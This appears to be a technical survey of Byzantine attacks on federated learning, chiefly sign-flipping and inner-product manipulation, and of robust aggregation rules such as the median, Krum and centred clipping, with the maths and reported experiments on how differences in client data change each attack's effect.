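# Sign-flipping and related Byzantine attacks on federated learning, and how differences in client data change their effect

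## Federated learning, Byzantine clients and robust averaging

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate machines, typically phones. Each machine, or client, computes a change to the shared model that would make it fit that client's data better. It sends only that change to a central server, which combines the clients' changes and updates the model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method's name and its standard algorithm.

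The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot directly check whether a client computed its model update honestly. A client that may send anything, whether through a fault or malice, is called Byzantine, a term from distributed computing. The simplest Byzantine attack is sign-flipping, in which the client computes its true update and sends it with the sign reversed. The harm depends on how the server combines the updates it receives and how much the honest clients' data differ.

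### One round of training

A model is a list of $d$ numbers, its parameters $\theta$. A loss function measures how badly the model fits a set of examples, and the gradient of the loss is the vector pointing in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes repeated small steps the other way. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent) one round runs as follows:

1. The server sends the current $\theta$ to the clients.
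2. Client $i$ computes $g_i$, the gradient of the loss on its own data, and sends it back.
3. The server turns the vectors it has received into a single vector $R$, the aggregate.
4. The server replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \gamma R$, where the learning rate $\gamma$ sets the length of the step.

McMahan and colleagues took $R$ to be the average gradient, weighted by how many examples each client holds. The robust rules below weight every client equally.

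In FedAvg (federated averaging), each client takes many gradient steps on its own data and returns the resulting model to the server, which averages the models. For example, a phone with 600 examples that makes five passes over them in batches of ten takes 300 steps per round. If each client takes only one step, using all its data, FedAvg is the same as FedSGD, because the average of $\theta - \gamma g_i$ is $\theta$ minus $\gamma$ times the average gradient. The extra local steps reduce communication, which is the scarce resource on phones. In the original experiments, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than FedSGD. Using FedAvg instead of FedSGD changes little for an attacker, because the server still receives one vector per client, and the change in the model, $\theta - \theta_i$, takes the place of the gradient. Most of the theory is about gradients and applies to FedAvg only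 approximately.

### The threat model

Of $n$ clients, $f$ are Byzantine, a fraction $\delta = f/n$. The server is trustworthy and usually has a value for $f$, but it does not know which clients are Byzantine. Byzantine clients may send any vector, change it every round and coordinate. The theory requires $f < n/2$, since a Byzantine majority could pass itself off as the honest group.

Papers differ more on what attackers can see than on what they can send, and most of the theory assumes the worst case for what they can see. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), attackers know the server's rule and every vector the other clients send. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) also assumes they know the state of every other client, and *Fall of Empires* (2019) assumes they are omniscient.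 Such an attacker can compute the honest mean $\bar g$ exactly and base its attack on it. A more ordinary attacker sees only its own data and the model the server sends. It can reverse its own gradient or train on false labels, but it can only estimate $\bar g$, and the estimate gets worse the less its data resemble the other clients' data. A guarantee against omniscient attackers also covers ordinary ones, but accuracy losses measured with omniscient attackers may overstate what a few compromised phones could do.

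Phones are often offline, so in practice the server draws only some of the clients each round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that the Byzantine share of each round's clients is then what matters. If 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine and the server draws ten at random, at least half of those drawn will be Byzantine in about one round in forty.

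### Why the direction of the aggregate matters

Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the average loss of the honest clients, which is what the server wants to reduce. If the honest clients use all their data, $\bar g$ is the gradient of $\ell$, and for a small step

$$\ell(\theta - \gamma R) \approx \ell(\theta) - \gamma \langle R, \bar g\rangle .$$

The inner product $\langle R, \bar g\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and it is positive when the angle between the two vectors is less than 90 degrees. The error in the approximation is at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\gamma^2\lVert R\rVert^2$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change from point to point. This error shrinks with $\gamma^2$, while the inner-product term shrinks only with $\gamma$, so for small enough steps the loss falls if the inner product is positive and rises if it is negative.

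An aggregate closer to $\bar g$ can increase the loss while a more distant one reduces it, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let $\ell(\theta) = \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ and $\theta = (4, 3)$, so the loss is 12.5 and the gradient is $\bar g = (4, 3)$, and let the step size be $\gamma = 0.1$. The aggregate $R = (4, -3)$ has the wrong sign in its second coordinate and is at distance 6 from $\bar g$, but its inner product with $\bar g$ is $16 - 9 = 7$ and the loss falls to 11.93. The aggregate $R = (-0.4, -0.3)$ is shorter and closer, at distance 5.5, but it points in the opposite direction to $\bar g$, so the inner product is $-2.5$ and the loss rises to 12.75.

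Blanchard and colleagues define an aggregation rule as resilient if the expected aggregate's inner product with the true gradient is positive by a stated margin, and the aggregate's moments up to the fourth are bounded. The second condition keeps rare, enormous outputs from disrupting training.

### Rules for combining the vectors

The server receives vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with $x_i = g_i$ if client $i$ is honest. The last column of the table shows each rule applied to five clients, each sending one number. Four honest clients send 1, 2, 3 and 6, whose mean is 3, and a Byzantine client sends −100.

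| Rule | Aggregate $R$ | Intuition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac1n\sum_i x_i$ | Every client has equal pull, without limit | −17.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $[R]_k = \mathrm{median}([x_1]_k,\dots,[x_n]_k)$ | The middle value in each coordinate | 2 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | $[R]_k = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{j=f+1}^{n-f}[x]_{k,(j)}$, values in ascending order | Drop the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest, average the rest | 2 |
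| Geometric median | $\arg\min_y \sum_i \lVert y - x_i\rVert$ | The point with the smallest total distance to all vectors | 2 |
| Krum | the $x_i$ with the smallest $\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2$, where $N_i$ holds its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours | The one vector in the tightest crowd | 2 |
| Centred clipping | $v + \frac1n\sum_i (x_i - v)\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right)$ | Average the departures from a guess $v$, none longer than $\tau$ | 2.2 (with $v=2.5$, $\tau=2$) |

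Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine client can make any fixed weighted sum with non-zero weights, including the mean, equal any vector it chooses. To make the mean of $n$ vectors equal $U$, client $n$ sends $nU - \sum_{i<n} x_i$, where $x_i$ is the vector sent by client $i$. If four honest clients all send $(4, 3)$, a fifth that sends $(-36, -27)$ turns the mean into $(-4, -3)$. An attacker that cannot see the other vectors can still do damage by sending one long enough to swamp them.

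Krum scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to only its nearest $n-f-2$ vectors, because two Byzantine clients could control the choice if all distances counted. One could send a vector far enough away to pull the average of all the vectors away from the honest ones, and the other could send exactly that average, which would have the smallest sum of squared distances. Counting only near neighbours stops the remote vector from helping the attack. Krum needs about $n^2$ distance computations per round and requires $n \ge 2f+3$. In the earlier example, where ten of 100 clients take part in each round, it can therefore tolerate three Byzantine clients, but about one round in nine has more.

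Centred clipping needs a starting guess $v$, and the natural choice is the aggregate from the previous round. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) introduced the rule, which the server can repeat using each result as the next $v$, and proved that one step is enough from a good starting point. No client can move the result by more than $\tau/n$ in a step, however long its vector. For $\delta \le 0.1$, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) bounds the squared error after $m$ steps by $(9.7\delta)^m$ times the squared error of the starting guess, plus $8000\,\delta$ times a bound on the spread of the honest vectors. At $\delta = 0.1$ the first term shrinks very slowly, by a factor of 0.97 per step.

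All the robust rules in the table give values near 2, although the honest mean is 3. They discount the honest client at 6 along with the attacker at −100 because the numbers don't show which of the two is honest.

### Differences between clients, and noise within them

That honest outlier is a small case of heterogeneity: clients hold different data, so their gradients at the same model differ. One person's phone does not contain a representative sample of everyone's messages. The natural measure is the mean squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean,

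$$V = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \mathrm{honest}} \lVert g_i - \bar g\rVert^2 ,$$

which is 3.5 for the four honest numbers above.

Experimenters mostly create heterogeneity by splitting a standard image dataset unevenly among clients. They divide the image classes in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how even the proportions are. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call $\alpha = 10$ low heterogeneity, $\alpha = 1$ moderate and $\alpha = 0.1$ extreme; at 0.1 a client may well hold images of only one class. Because $\alpha$ describes the data and not the gradients, the same $\alpha$ can give a different $V$ on another dataset or later in the same training run.

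Honest gradients also differ for a duller reason. Clients usually estimate the gradient from a random minibatch of $b$ examples, so even clients with identical data would send slightly different vectors. If $\zeta^2$ is the spread of the clients' exact gradients and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a gradient from one example, then on average

$$V \approx \zeta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{b}.$$

With $\zeta^2 = 4$ and $\sigma^2 = 100$, raising the batch size from 25 to 400 lowers $V$ from 8 to 4.25, and no batch size brings it below 4. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) derived a similar split for linear regression in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*. In their bound, the sampling terms fall in inverse proportion to the number of fresh examples per client, but the differences between the clients' true parameters remain.

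Averaging each client's gradients over time also reduces noise without removing the differences caused by client data. In the experiments of *Fixing by Mixing*, clients send momentum, a running average of their gradients in which the previous average has weight $\beta$. Allouah and colleagues proved a bound on the spread of these vectors. Momentum multiplies the bound's noise term by $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$, about 0.05 at the usual $\beta = 0.9$, but leaves the heterogeneity term unchanged.

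When all clients draw from the same distribution, attackers can hide only in the noise of the honest gradients, and the server can remove most of that noise. Krum's original guarantee shows how much noise reduction may be necessary. It holds only if the standard deviation of the honest gradients, times a factor that depends on $n$ and $f$, is smaller than the length of the true gradient. For $n = 17$ and $f = 4$, the factor is about 9.7, so the standard deviation must stay below roughly a tenth of the gradient's length. Larger batches can achieve that, at least until the gradient itself becomes small.

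Robust averaging rules can fail even without an attack when clients have different data. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 20 honest clients, with some digits much rarer than others. When every client had the same mix of digits, all the rules reached about 98 or 99% accuracy. When the clients had different digits, accuracy fell to 80% with the median, 83% with the geometric median and 90% with Krum, because the models learned only the two or three most common digits. Accuracy stayed near 99% with the plain mean and centred clipping.

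### The robustness coefficient

The robustness coefficient $\kappa$ of a rule is the smallest number for which

$$\lVert R - \bar g\rVert^2 \le \kappa V$$

holds for every possible set of $n$ vectors and every choice of which $n-f$ of them are honest. For the mean no finite number will do. Allouah and colleagues introduced the inequality in *Fixing by Mixing* without insisting on the smallest number; Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, added that requirement, which makes $\kappa$ a single well-defined property of a rule.

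No rule can have $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. Suppose $n-f$ clients send 0 and $f$ clients send 1. If the clients at 0 are the honest ones, then $V = 0$ and the rule has to return exactly 0. The honest group could instead be all the clients at 1 together with $n-2f$ of those at 0. The vectors are the same, so the rule still returns 0, but the honest mean is now $f/(n-f)$ and $V = f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$. Dividing the squared error by $V$ gives $f/(n-2f)$. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) lists the bound as 0.33, 0.75 and 2 for Byzantine shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The bound grows without limit as the share approaches one half.

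The table gives the values from *Fixing by Mixing* for 17 clients, 4 of them Byzantine, as in that paper's experiments. It lists each value first without its numerical constants and then as proved.

| Rule | $\kappa$, ignoring constants | Proved upper bound at $n=17$, $f=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule (lower bound) | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | at least 0.44 |
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 3.9 |
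| Krum | $1+\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 8.7 |
| Geometric median | $\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 8.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 8.3 |

The trimmed mean's coefficient $\kappa$ goes to zero with the share of Byzantine clients, but the coefficients of the median, the geometric median and Krum do not. If half the honest clients send −1 and half send +1, then $\bar g = 0$ and $V = 1$. Adding one Byzantine client that sends +1 makes +1 the majority value, so these three rules all return 1. Their $\kappa$ is therefore at least 1 in this case, however many honest clients there are.

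I would not read more than that into the ranking, because Krum looks better than the medians when constants are ignored and slightly worse when they are included, and all these figures are upper limits. Bareilles and colleagues lowered Krum's limit to 8.4 for these 17 clients and proved that the true value is at least 1.6. For MultiKrum, which averages the $n-f$ vectors with the best Krum scores, their lower and upper bounds are 1.8 and 5.3.

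A small $\kappa$ can protect the direction of the aggregate. If $\kappa V < \lVert\bar g\rVert^2$, then $R$ is closer to $\bar g$ than the origin is, so $R$ has a positive inner product with $\bar g$. Even a rule that met the lower bound exactly would guarantee this only when $V < 3\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$ at a Byzantine share of 0.2, and only when $V < \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$ at 0.4. Near the end of training, $\bar g$ approaches zero. With heterogeneous data $V$ generally does not, because the clients' gradients still point in different directions, so the guarantee eventually no longer applies.

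The convergence theorem in *Fixing by Mixing* has the same limit in it. If $V$ never exceeds $G^2$, then after $T$ rounds of full-gradient descent with $\gamma = 1/L$ the server can pick out a model at which

$$\lVert \bar g\rVert^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\ell(\theta_0) - \ell^*)}{T},$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting model and $\ell^*$ the lowest possible loss. More rounds remove the last term and leave $4\kappa G^2$ untouched. A fixed ceiling on $V$ is itself too strict for something as simple as least-squares regression, which is why Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, let the ceiling rise with $\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$, an assumption known as $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity, and found that the breakdown point then drops below one half.

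## Sign-flipping against plain averaging

The plain mean has no finite robustness coefficient, yet most federated learning software still relies on it. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 platforms from companies and universities. All 14 offer FedAvg, but only three list any rule designed to resist false updates.

### Variants of the attack

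In the basic form of sign-flipping, Byzantine client $j$ sends $-g_j$, where $g_j$ is its true gradient. In a stronger form, it sends $-c\,g_j$ with $c > 1$. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) point out in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* that the client needs only its own gradient for either form, unlike in inner-product manipulation, where attackers send the negated mean of the honest clients' gradients.

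With $c = 1$ the false vector is exactly as long as the true one, so a server that rejects or shortens unusually long vectors will not normally alter it. Enlarging the vector makes it easier to detect. In *FedReason* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026), a language model inspected the clients' updates and wrote the aggregation rule. When three of ten clients sent flipped updates with $c = 3$, the model excluded all three from the first round. In the run whose transcript the paper describes, it had identified three updates about three times as long as the median. Chen and colleagues leave enlarged updates out of their realistic threat model, partly because they are so conspicuous. However, a server can see the length of each update only if it receives the updates separately, and some platforms use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only their sum.

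In FedAvg there is more than one thing to flip, and papers call all of the following sign-flipping:

- **The finished update.** The client trains normally and sends the negative of the change in its model. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, use this version. The result is the mirror image of an honest update, so the algebra for gradients carries over.
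- **Every local step.** In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the client reverses each gradient during local training and so climbs the loss for the whole round.
- **The weights.** Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut (2025), in *FedSV*, have the client negate the trained model itself. If $\theta_i$ is close to $\theta$, averaging $-\theta_i$ from a fraction $\delta$ of clients gives roughly $(1-2\delta)\theta$, which shrinks the model towards zero. The weights keep their length, but the implied change from the server's model is about $-2\theta$, usually far longer than an honest update.

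Flipping every local step can enlarge the update without any explicit factor $c$. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$ in one dimension, the learning rate is 0.1, and each client starts at distance 1 from the minimum. An honest client multiplies its distance by 0.9 at each step, so after 50 steps it has moved 0.99 towards the minimum. An attacker that flips every step multiplies its distance by 1.1 and moves 116 away from the minimum. The gradient is proportional to the distance from the minimum, so the honest client's steps shrink while the attacker's grow. Neural networks have more complicated losses, but the same imbalance is likely when clients take many local steps.

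### Slowing and reversal

Suppose the Byzantine clients hold typical data, so that their true gradients average to $\bar g$ as well. Of the $n$ vectors, $n - f$ then average to $\bar g$ and $f$ average to $-c\,\bar g$, and the mean is

$$R = (1-\delta)\,\bar g - \delta c\,\bar g = \bigl(1 - \delta(1+c)\bigr)\,\bar g .$$

With $\delta = 0.2$ and $c = 1$, $R = 0.6\,\bar g$. The step still points in the right direction, but the loss falls only 60% as fast. If the same clients had sent zeros, the average would be $0.8\,\bar g$, so flipping the gradients shrinks it by twice as much as sending zeros. To reverse the mean, the attackers need $c > (1-\delta)/\delta$, which is 4 here.

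| Byzantine share $\delta$ | Mean when $c = 1$ | Reversal needs $c$ above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.8\,\bar g$ | 9 |
| 0.2 | $0.6\,\bar g$ | 4 |
| 0.3 | $0.4\,\bar g$ | 2.3 |
| 0.4 | $0.2\,\bar g$ | 1.5 |

A minority with typical data can therefore never reverse the mean with unscaled flips. It can with scaled flips, as in the *FedReason* experiment. The ten clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, split with $\alpha = 0.5$. FedAvg weights clients by how much data they hold, and the three attackers had 29% of the weight on average. At $c = 3$ the multiplier is $1 - 0.29 \times 4 = -0.16$. The attack reduced accuracy under FedAvg from 87.34% to 10.00%, the level expected from random guessing.

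Xiao and colleagues simulated 40 clients, of which 12 were Byzantine in one setting. They drew ten clients at random each round, so $\delta$ varied between rounds. On average, an unscaled flip leaves the mean update at 40% of its length. But about one draw in eleven contains exactly five Byzantine clients, whose updates cancel the honest ones on average. About one in forty contains more than five, which reverses the step. Such rounds are too rare to stop training by themselves.

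A server that knew about the attack could undo the slowdown by raising the learning rate if the gradients were exact, but not if they were noisy. Reversing a random error does not make it smaller, so the average of ten minibatch gradients is as noisy with four of them flipped as with none, while its signal falls to a fifth. The signal-to-noise ratio is then about a quarter of what it would be if the server averaged only the six honest gradients. A higher learning rate does not improve this ratio because it scales the signal and the noise equally.

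### An early test, and detection from past gradients

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested this case by training an image classifier with ten clients, four of which sent $-g_j$. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Averaging only the honest gradients gave 91.7% and 68.0% accuracy, respectively. Averaging all ten gave 81.4% and 38.3%, so the attack substantially reduced accuracy but did not stop training.

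The robust rules did worse than the mean they were meant to replace:

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ten clients | 81.4% | 38.3% |
| Geometric median | 59.65% | 10.19% |
| Krum | 57.03% | 10.93% |
| Krum, with three attackers | 70.87% | 28.34% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 22% | 2.13% |
| Zeno | 22.4% | 2.59% |
| SafeguardSGD | 92.08% | 68.08% |

Four attackers among ten clients is one more than Krum's guarantee allows, so the table has a second row for it. Krum and this version of the geometric median both return a single client's gradient. If the noise in each gradient is much larger than $\bar g$, a flipped gradient is hardly further from the honest ones than they are from each other, and the choice is close to random. A random choice picks an honest gradient six times in ten and a flipped one four times in ten, so its average is $0.2\,\bar g$, the same as the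 mean's, but with ten times the noise variance. Sign-flipping may not be the main cause of the coordinate-wise median's failure, because the median reached only 32% on CIFAR-10 under label flipping, an attack that barely affected several other defences.

In Zeno, the server tests each gradient on a few examples of its own. It scores a vector $u$ by how much a step along $-u$ reduces the loss on those examples, minus a small penalty for the length of $u$, and averages the $n-f$ vectors with the highest scores. In this test the server used ten examples, which Allen-Zhu and colleagues say is too few to tell whether a gradient has the right sign. A larger sample would help, but they chose ten to keep the server's work comparable to a client's.

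SafeguardSGD adds up each client's gradients over many rounds. It chooses as a reference a client whose sum is close to the sums of more than half of the others, and permanently excludes any client whose sum is too far from the reference. Over $t$ rounds, random noise moves an honest client's sum by an amount that grows like $\sqrt t$. A flipped gradient differs from an honest one by about $2\bar g$ in each round, so the difference between their sums grows like $t$ as long as the gradients keep a similar direction. In the CIFAR-10 run, at round 150, honest clients were at most 6.9 from the reference client, while a Byzantine client could be more than 11 away. The server had caught all four attackers by then.

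A weaker flip did more damage against this defence. When the attackers sent $-0.6\,g_j$, SafeguardSGD caught none of them, and accuracy fell to about 89% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on CIFAR-100. At $-0.7\,g_j$ it began to catch some. On a server with no defence, the $-0.6\,g_j$ attack would be milder than the full flip, because it leaves a mean of $0.36\,\bar g$ instead of $0.2\,\bar g$. It did more damage here only because it stayed under the detection threshold.

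SafeguardSGD's guarantee assumes that all honest clients have the same gradient apart from noise. If their data differ, an honest client's gradient differs from the others in a consistent direction, so its sum also drifts away from theirs in proportion to $t$. Summing over more steps then makes unusual honest clients stand out more, along with the attackers.

### When clients hold different data

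Heterogeneity makes a flipped gradient both less harmful for its length and harder to spot, provided the attackers' data resemble the honest clients' data. For a client drawn from the same population, the inner product $\langle -g_i, \bar g\rangle$ averages $-\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$, however much the clients differ. The mean squared length of the gradients is $\lVert\bar g\rVert^2 + V$, which grows with the differences. Dividing the inner product by the length of $\bar g$ and the typical length of $g_i$ gives

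$$\frac{-\lVert\bar g\rVert^2}{\lVert\bar g\rVert\sqrt{\lVert\bar g\rVert^2 + V}} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + V/\lVert\bar g\rVert^2}} .$$

If all clients have the same gradient, this is $-1$, and the flipped vector points directly opposite $\bar g$. It is $-\tfrac12$ at $V = 3\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$ and $-0.1$ at $V = 99\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$. The rest of the vector reflects what is peculiar to that client's data.

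The attacker is harder to find when $V$ is large relative to $\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$. An honest gradient lies at a mean squared distance $V$ from $\bar g$, and a flipped one at $V + 4\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$. The flipped gradient's mean squared distance is 41 times the honest one's when $V = 0.1\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$, 2.3 times when $V = 3\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$, and only 1.1 times when $V = 40\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$. Late in training, $\bar g$ shrinks and $V$ does not, so distance from $\bar g$ is of little use for telling flipped gradients from honest ones.

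Neither effect protects the mean, because it does not limit the length of updates and $V$ does not appear in the formula for $R$. If anything, experiments suggest the opposite. Li and colleagues trained models with 20 clients, five of which flipped the signs of their updates without enlarging the updates. They did this first with the same mix of classes on every client and then with a split at $\alpha = 0.1$. The table gives the accuracy of plain averaging without and with the attack. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

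| Data and algorithm | Same mix of classes | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FedSGD | 97.13% → 95.19% | 96.70% → 18.18% |
| CIFAR-10, FedSGD | 82.35% → 57.62% | 81.15% → 26.48% |
| MNIST, FedAvg | 98.13% → 11.35% | 96.87% → 8.92% |
| CIFAR-10, FedAvg | 80.19% → 10.00% | 63.35% → 10.00% |

When all clients have the same mix of classes, the FedSGD results fit the formula, which gives $R = 0.5\,\bar g$. FedAvg collapsed even with this data, probably because the attackers reversed each of 50 local steps. At this Byzantine share, the average update reverses only if $c > 3$. In the one-dimensional example above, the climbing client's update is already more than three times as long as the honest one after 13 steps.

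The collapse of FedSGD at $\alpha = 0.1$ needs another explanation, and the likeliest is that five clients no longer hold typical data. Let $\ell_B$ be the average loss on the Byzantine clients' own data. A server that averages flipped gradients is in effect running gradient descent on

$$(1-\delta)\,\ell(\theta) - \delta c\,\ell_B(\theta),$$

which is a scaled-down copy of $\ell$ only if the two losses are the same. Now suppose every example has equal weight and the attackers hold a share $s$ of the examples of some class. The net weight on that class is $1 - s(1+c)$. With $c = 1$ this is negative once $s$ exceeds one half, and the server then trains the model to get that class wrong. For 5 attackers among 20 clients, a Dirichlet split at $\alpha = 0.1$ gives them more than half of any given class with probability 0.18, so on average they control about two classes in ten. The usual classification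 loss has no upper limit, so the model can go on getting worse at those classes indefinitely and ruin its performance on the rest.

Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their FedSGD runs weighted all clients equally regardless of dataset size, so the figure of two classes is only a rough guide. Their results with centred clipping give the explanation mixed support. If a few very large gradients cause the collapse, limiting their length should help. On MNIST, centred clipping raised accuracy from 18.18% to 82.70%, but on CIFAR-10 it reached only 10.00%, which is worse than plain averaging.

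Two further MNIST studies tested sign-flipping against defences when each client held only a few classes. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) used ten clients, of which one, two or three sent $-g_j$. It mainly compared two rules, minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) and the Box rule. MDA finds the $n-f$ vectors with the smallest maximum distance between any two, and averages them. For each coordinate, the Box rule trims the extreme values, intersects the range of the remaining values with the range of all averages that $n-f$ clients could produce, and returns the midpoint of the intersection.

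When every client had the same mix of digits, MDA and Box both exceeded 90% accuracy, even with three attackers. Mild heterogeneity, in which a client might hold 5% or 15% of a digit's images instead of 10%, lowered accuracy by about two percentage points with two or three attackers. In the extreme case, where each client held only two digits, MDA reached 82% and Box 76% with one attacker. With two attackers, Box reached 57% and MDA became unstable. With three, neither rule converged.

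A simple count gives similar figures for the plain mean, which Cambus and colleagues did not test under attack. With ten digits and two per client, about two clients hold each digit. If one of them flips its gradient, the two gradients roughly cancel and the model cannot learn that digit. One attacker therefore stops the model from learning two digits and leaves 80% accuracy, and two attackers leave about 60%. The match may be a coincidence, but it could also mean that neither rule gave much protection. In a FedAvg test with the same mix of digits on every client, a single attacker stopped MDA from converging, although MDA had exceeded 97% accuracy without one.

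In the *FedSV* experiments, 20 clients held data for three digits each, and between 4 and 10 of them were Byzantine. Otmani and colleagues found sign-flipping more harmful than Gaussian noise or a backdoor, which trains the model to misclassify particular inputs, but they give no figures for those two attacks. The ranking is also weak evidence about flipped gradients, because these attackers negated the model's weights. The comparison with the backdoor is less informative too, because a backdoor is not meant to reduce overall accuracy.

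FedSV estimates each client's Shapley value, which is the average gain in test accuracy from adding that client's model to groups of other clients' models. The server then drops the cluster of clients with low values. With 40% of clients Byzantine, FedSV and MultiKrum given the true number of attackers both came close to the loss of unattacked training, while the coordinate-wise median failed to converge in 100 rounds. With half the clients Byzantine, only FedSV still worked.

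When the number of attackers was unknown and MultiKrum was set up as if half the clients were Byzantine, it was less accurate with 20% attackers than with 40%. Otmani and colleagues attribute this to how the digits were distributed among clients. In the 20% case, the attackers happened to hold half the images of 0, 1 and 2. The few honest clients with those digits had models far from everyone else's, so the server never selected them, and the global model was trained on no examples of the three digits.

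## Inner-product manipulation against the median and Krum

Sign-flipping clients reverse whatever gradients their own data produce, so several of them send several different vectors. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta studied attackers that can see the honest gradients and agree on a single vector. Every Byzantine client sends

$$-\varepsilon\,\bar g = -\frac{\varepsilon}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \mathrm{honest}} g_i ,$$

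with a positive $\varepsilon$ of the attackers' choosing. The aim is to make the inner product $\langle R, \bar g\rangle$ negative, hence the name inner-product manipulation (IPM).

Against the plain mean, IPM works like scaled sign-flipping by clients whose data is perfectly typical, and it reverses the aggregate only if $\varepsilon$ is large enough. The coordinate-wise median is most vulnerable when $\varepsilon$ is large, whereas Krum is most vulnerable when it is small.

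### Distance and direction

Many guarantees for robust rules bound the distance between the aggregate and $\bar g$. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta argued that such a bound does not guarantee the direction of the step once the norm of $\bar g$ falls below the bound, which eventually happens as training converges.

Training may still succeed without the guarantee. In *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) got reasonable accuracy even where the gradients varied too much, relative to the length of their mean, for the theory to apply.

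*Fall of Empires* proposed a new definition of tolerance. If all honest gradients have the same expectation $g$, a rule is tolerant when

$$\langle g, \mathbb{E}[R]\rangle \ge 0$$

whatever the Byzantine clients send. This is a low bar, since a server that always returned the zero vector would clear it. It is also less new than it looks, because Blanchard and colleagues' definition of resilience already required a positive inner product. Krum's guarantee holds only when noise is low, however: for 25 clients, 11 of them Byzantine, the standard deviation of the honest gradients must be less than about 1/59 of the length of the true gradient. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta did not dispute the guarantee. Their objection was that training itself eventually breaks its condition, because the gradient goes to zero and the noise does not.

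### Reversing the median

Let $h = n - f$ be the number of honest clients, and suppose they outnumber the attackers by one, so that $n = 2f+1$. Take a coordinate in which the true gradient is positive. If all $f$ attackers send values below the smallest honest value, they fill the lowest $f$ places in the ranking, and the median is the smallest honest value. If that value is negative, the step goes the wrong way in this coordinate.

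The theorem gives a condition under which this happens on average. It assumes that the honest gradients have a common expectation $g$ and a standard deviation of at least $\sigma$ in every coordinate. If every coordinate of $g$ is smaller in absolute value than

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{h-1}},$$

attackers can make $\langle g, \mathbb{E}[R]\rangle$ negative. For 13 honest clients the threshold is $0.29\sigma$.

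The proof uses the fact that the smallest of any $h$ numbers is at least $s/\sqrt{h-1}$ below their mean, where $s$ is their standard deviation. In the paper's example, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.1 and $s$ is 0.163, so the smallest value must be below zero. Two attackers that send −4 and −2 make the median −0.1.

$s$ is the spread of the values the server receives in one round, but the theorem replaces it with $\sigma$, the spread of the underlying distribution. This substitution can fail if the distribution is very skewed. For example, if one value in a hundred is very large and the rest are equal, the smallest of 13 is on average only about $0.1\sigma$ below the mean. For bell-shaped noise, however, the theorem greatly understates the attack's effect. The smallest of 13 values is on average $1.67\sigma$ below the mean, so the attack reverses any coordinate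 of the gradient smaller than that.

The attack can also work with well under half the clients. With 5 attackers among 25 clients, the median is the eighth smallest of the 20 honest values. For Gaussian noise, this is on average about $0.31\sigma$ below the mean, so small coordinates of the gradient still change sign.

IPM attackers do not place their values separately in each coordinate. They all send $-\varepsilon\bar g$, and the median for $n = 2f+1$ in a coordinate $k$ where $\bar g_k > 0$ is

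$$[R]_k = \max\bigl(-\varepsilon\,\bar g_k,\ \min_{i\ \mathrm{honest}} [g_i]_k\bigr).$$

If at least one honest value is below $-\varepsilon\bar g_k$, the attackers' values fall in the middle of the ranking and the server uses their value. Otherwise it uses the smallest honest value. Raising $\varepsilon$ therefore pushes the median further in the wrong direction until it reaches the smallest honest value. Raising $\varepsilon$ beyond that point has no effect, so an attacker facing the median loses nothing by choosing a very large $\varepsilon$.

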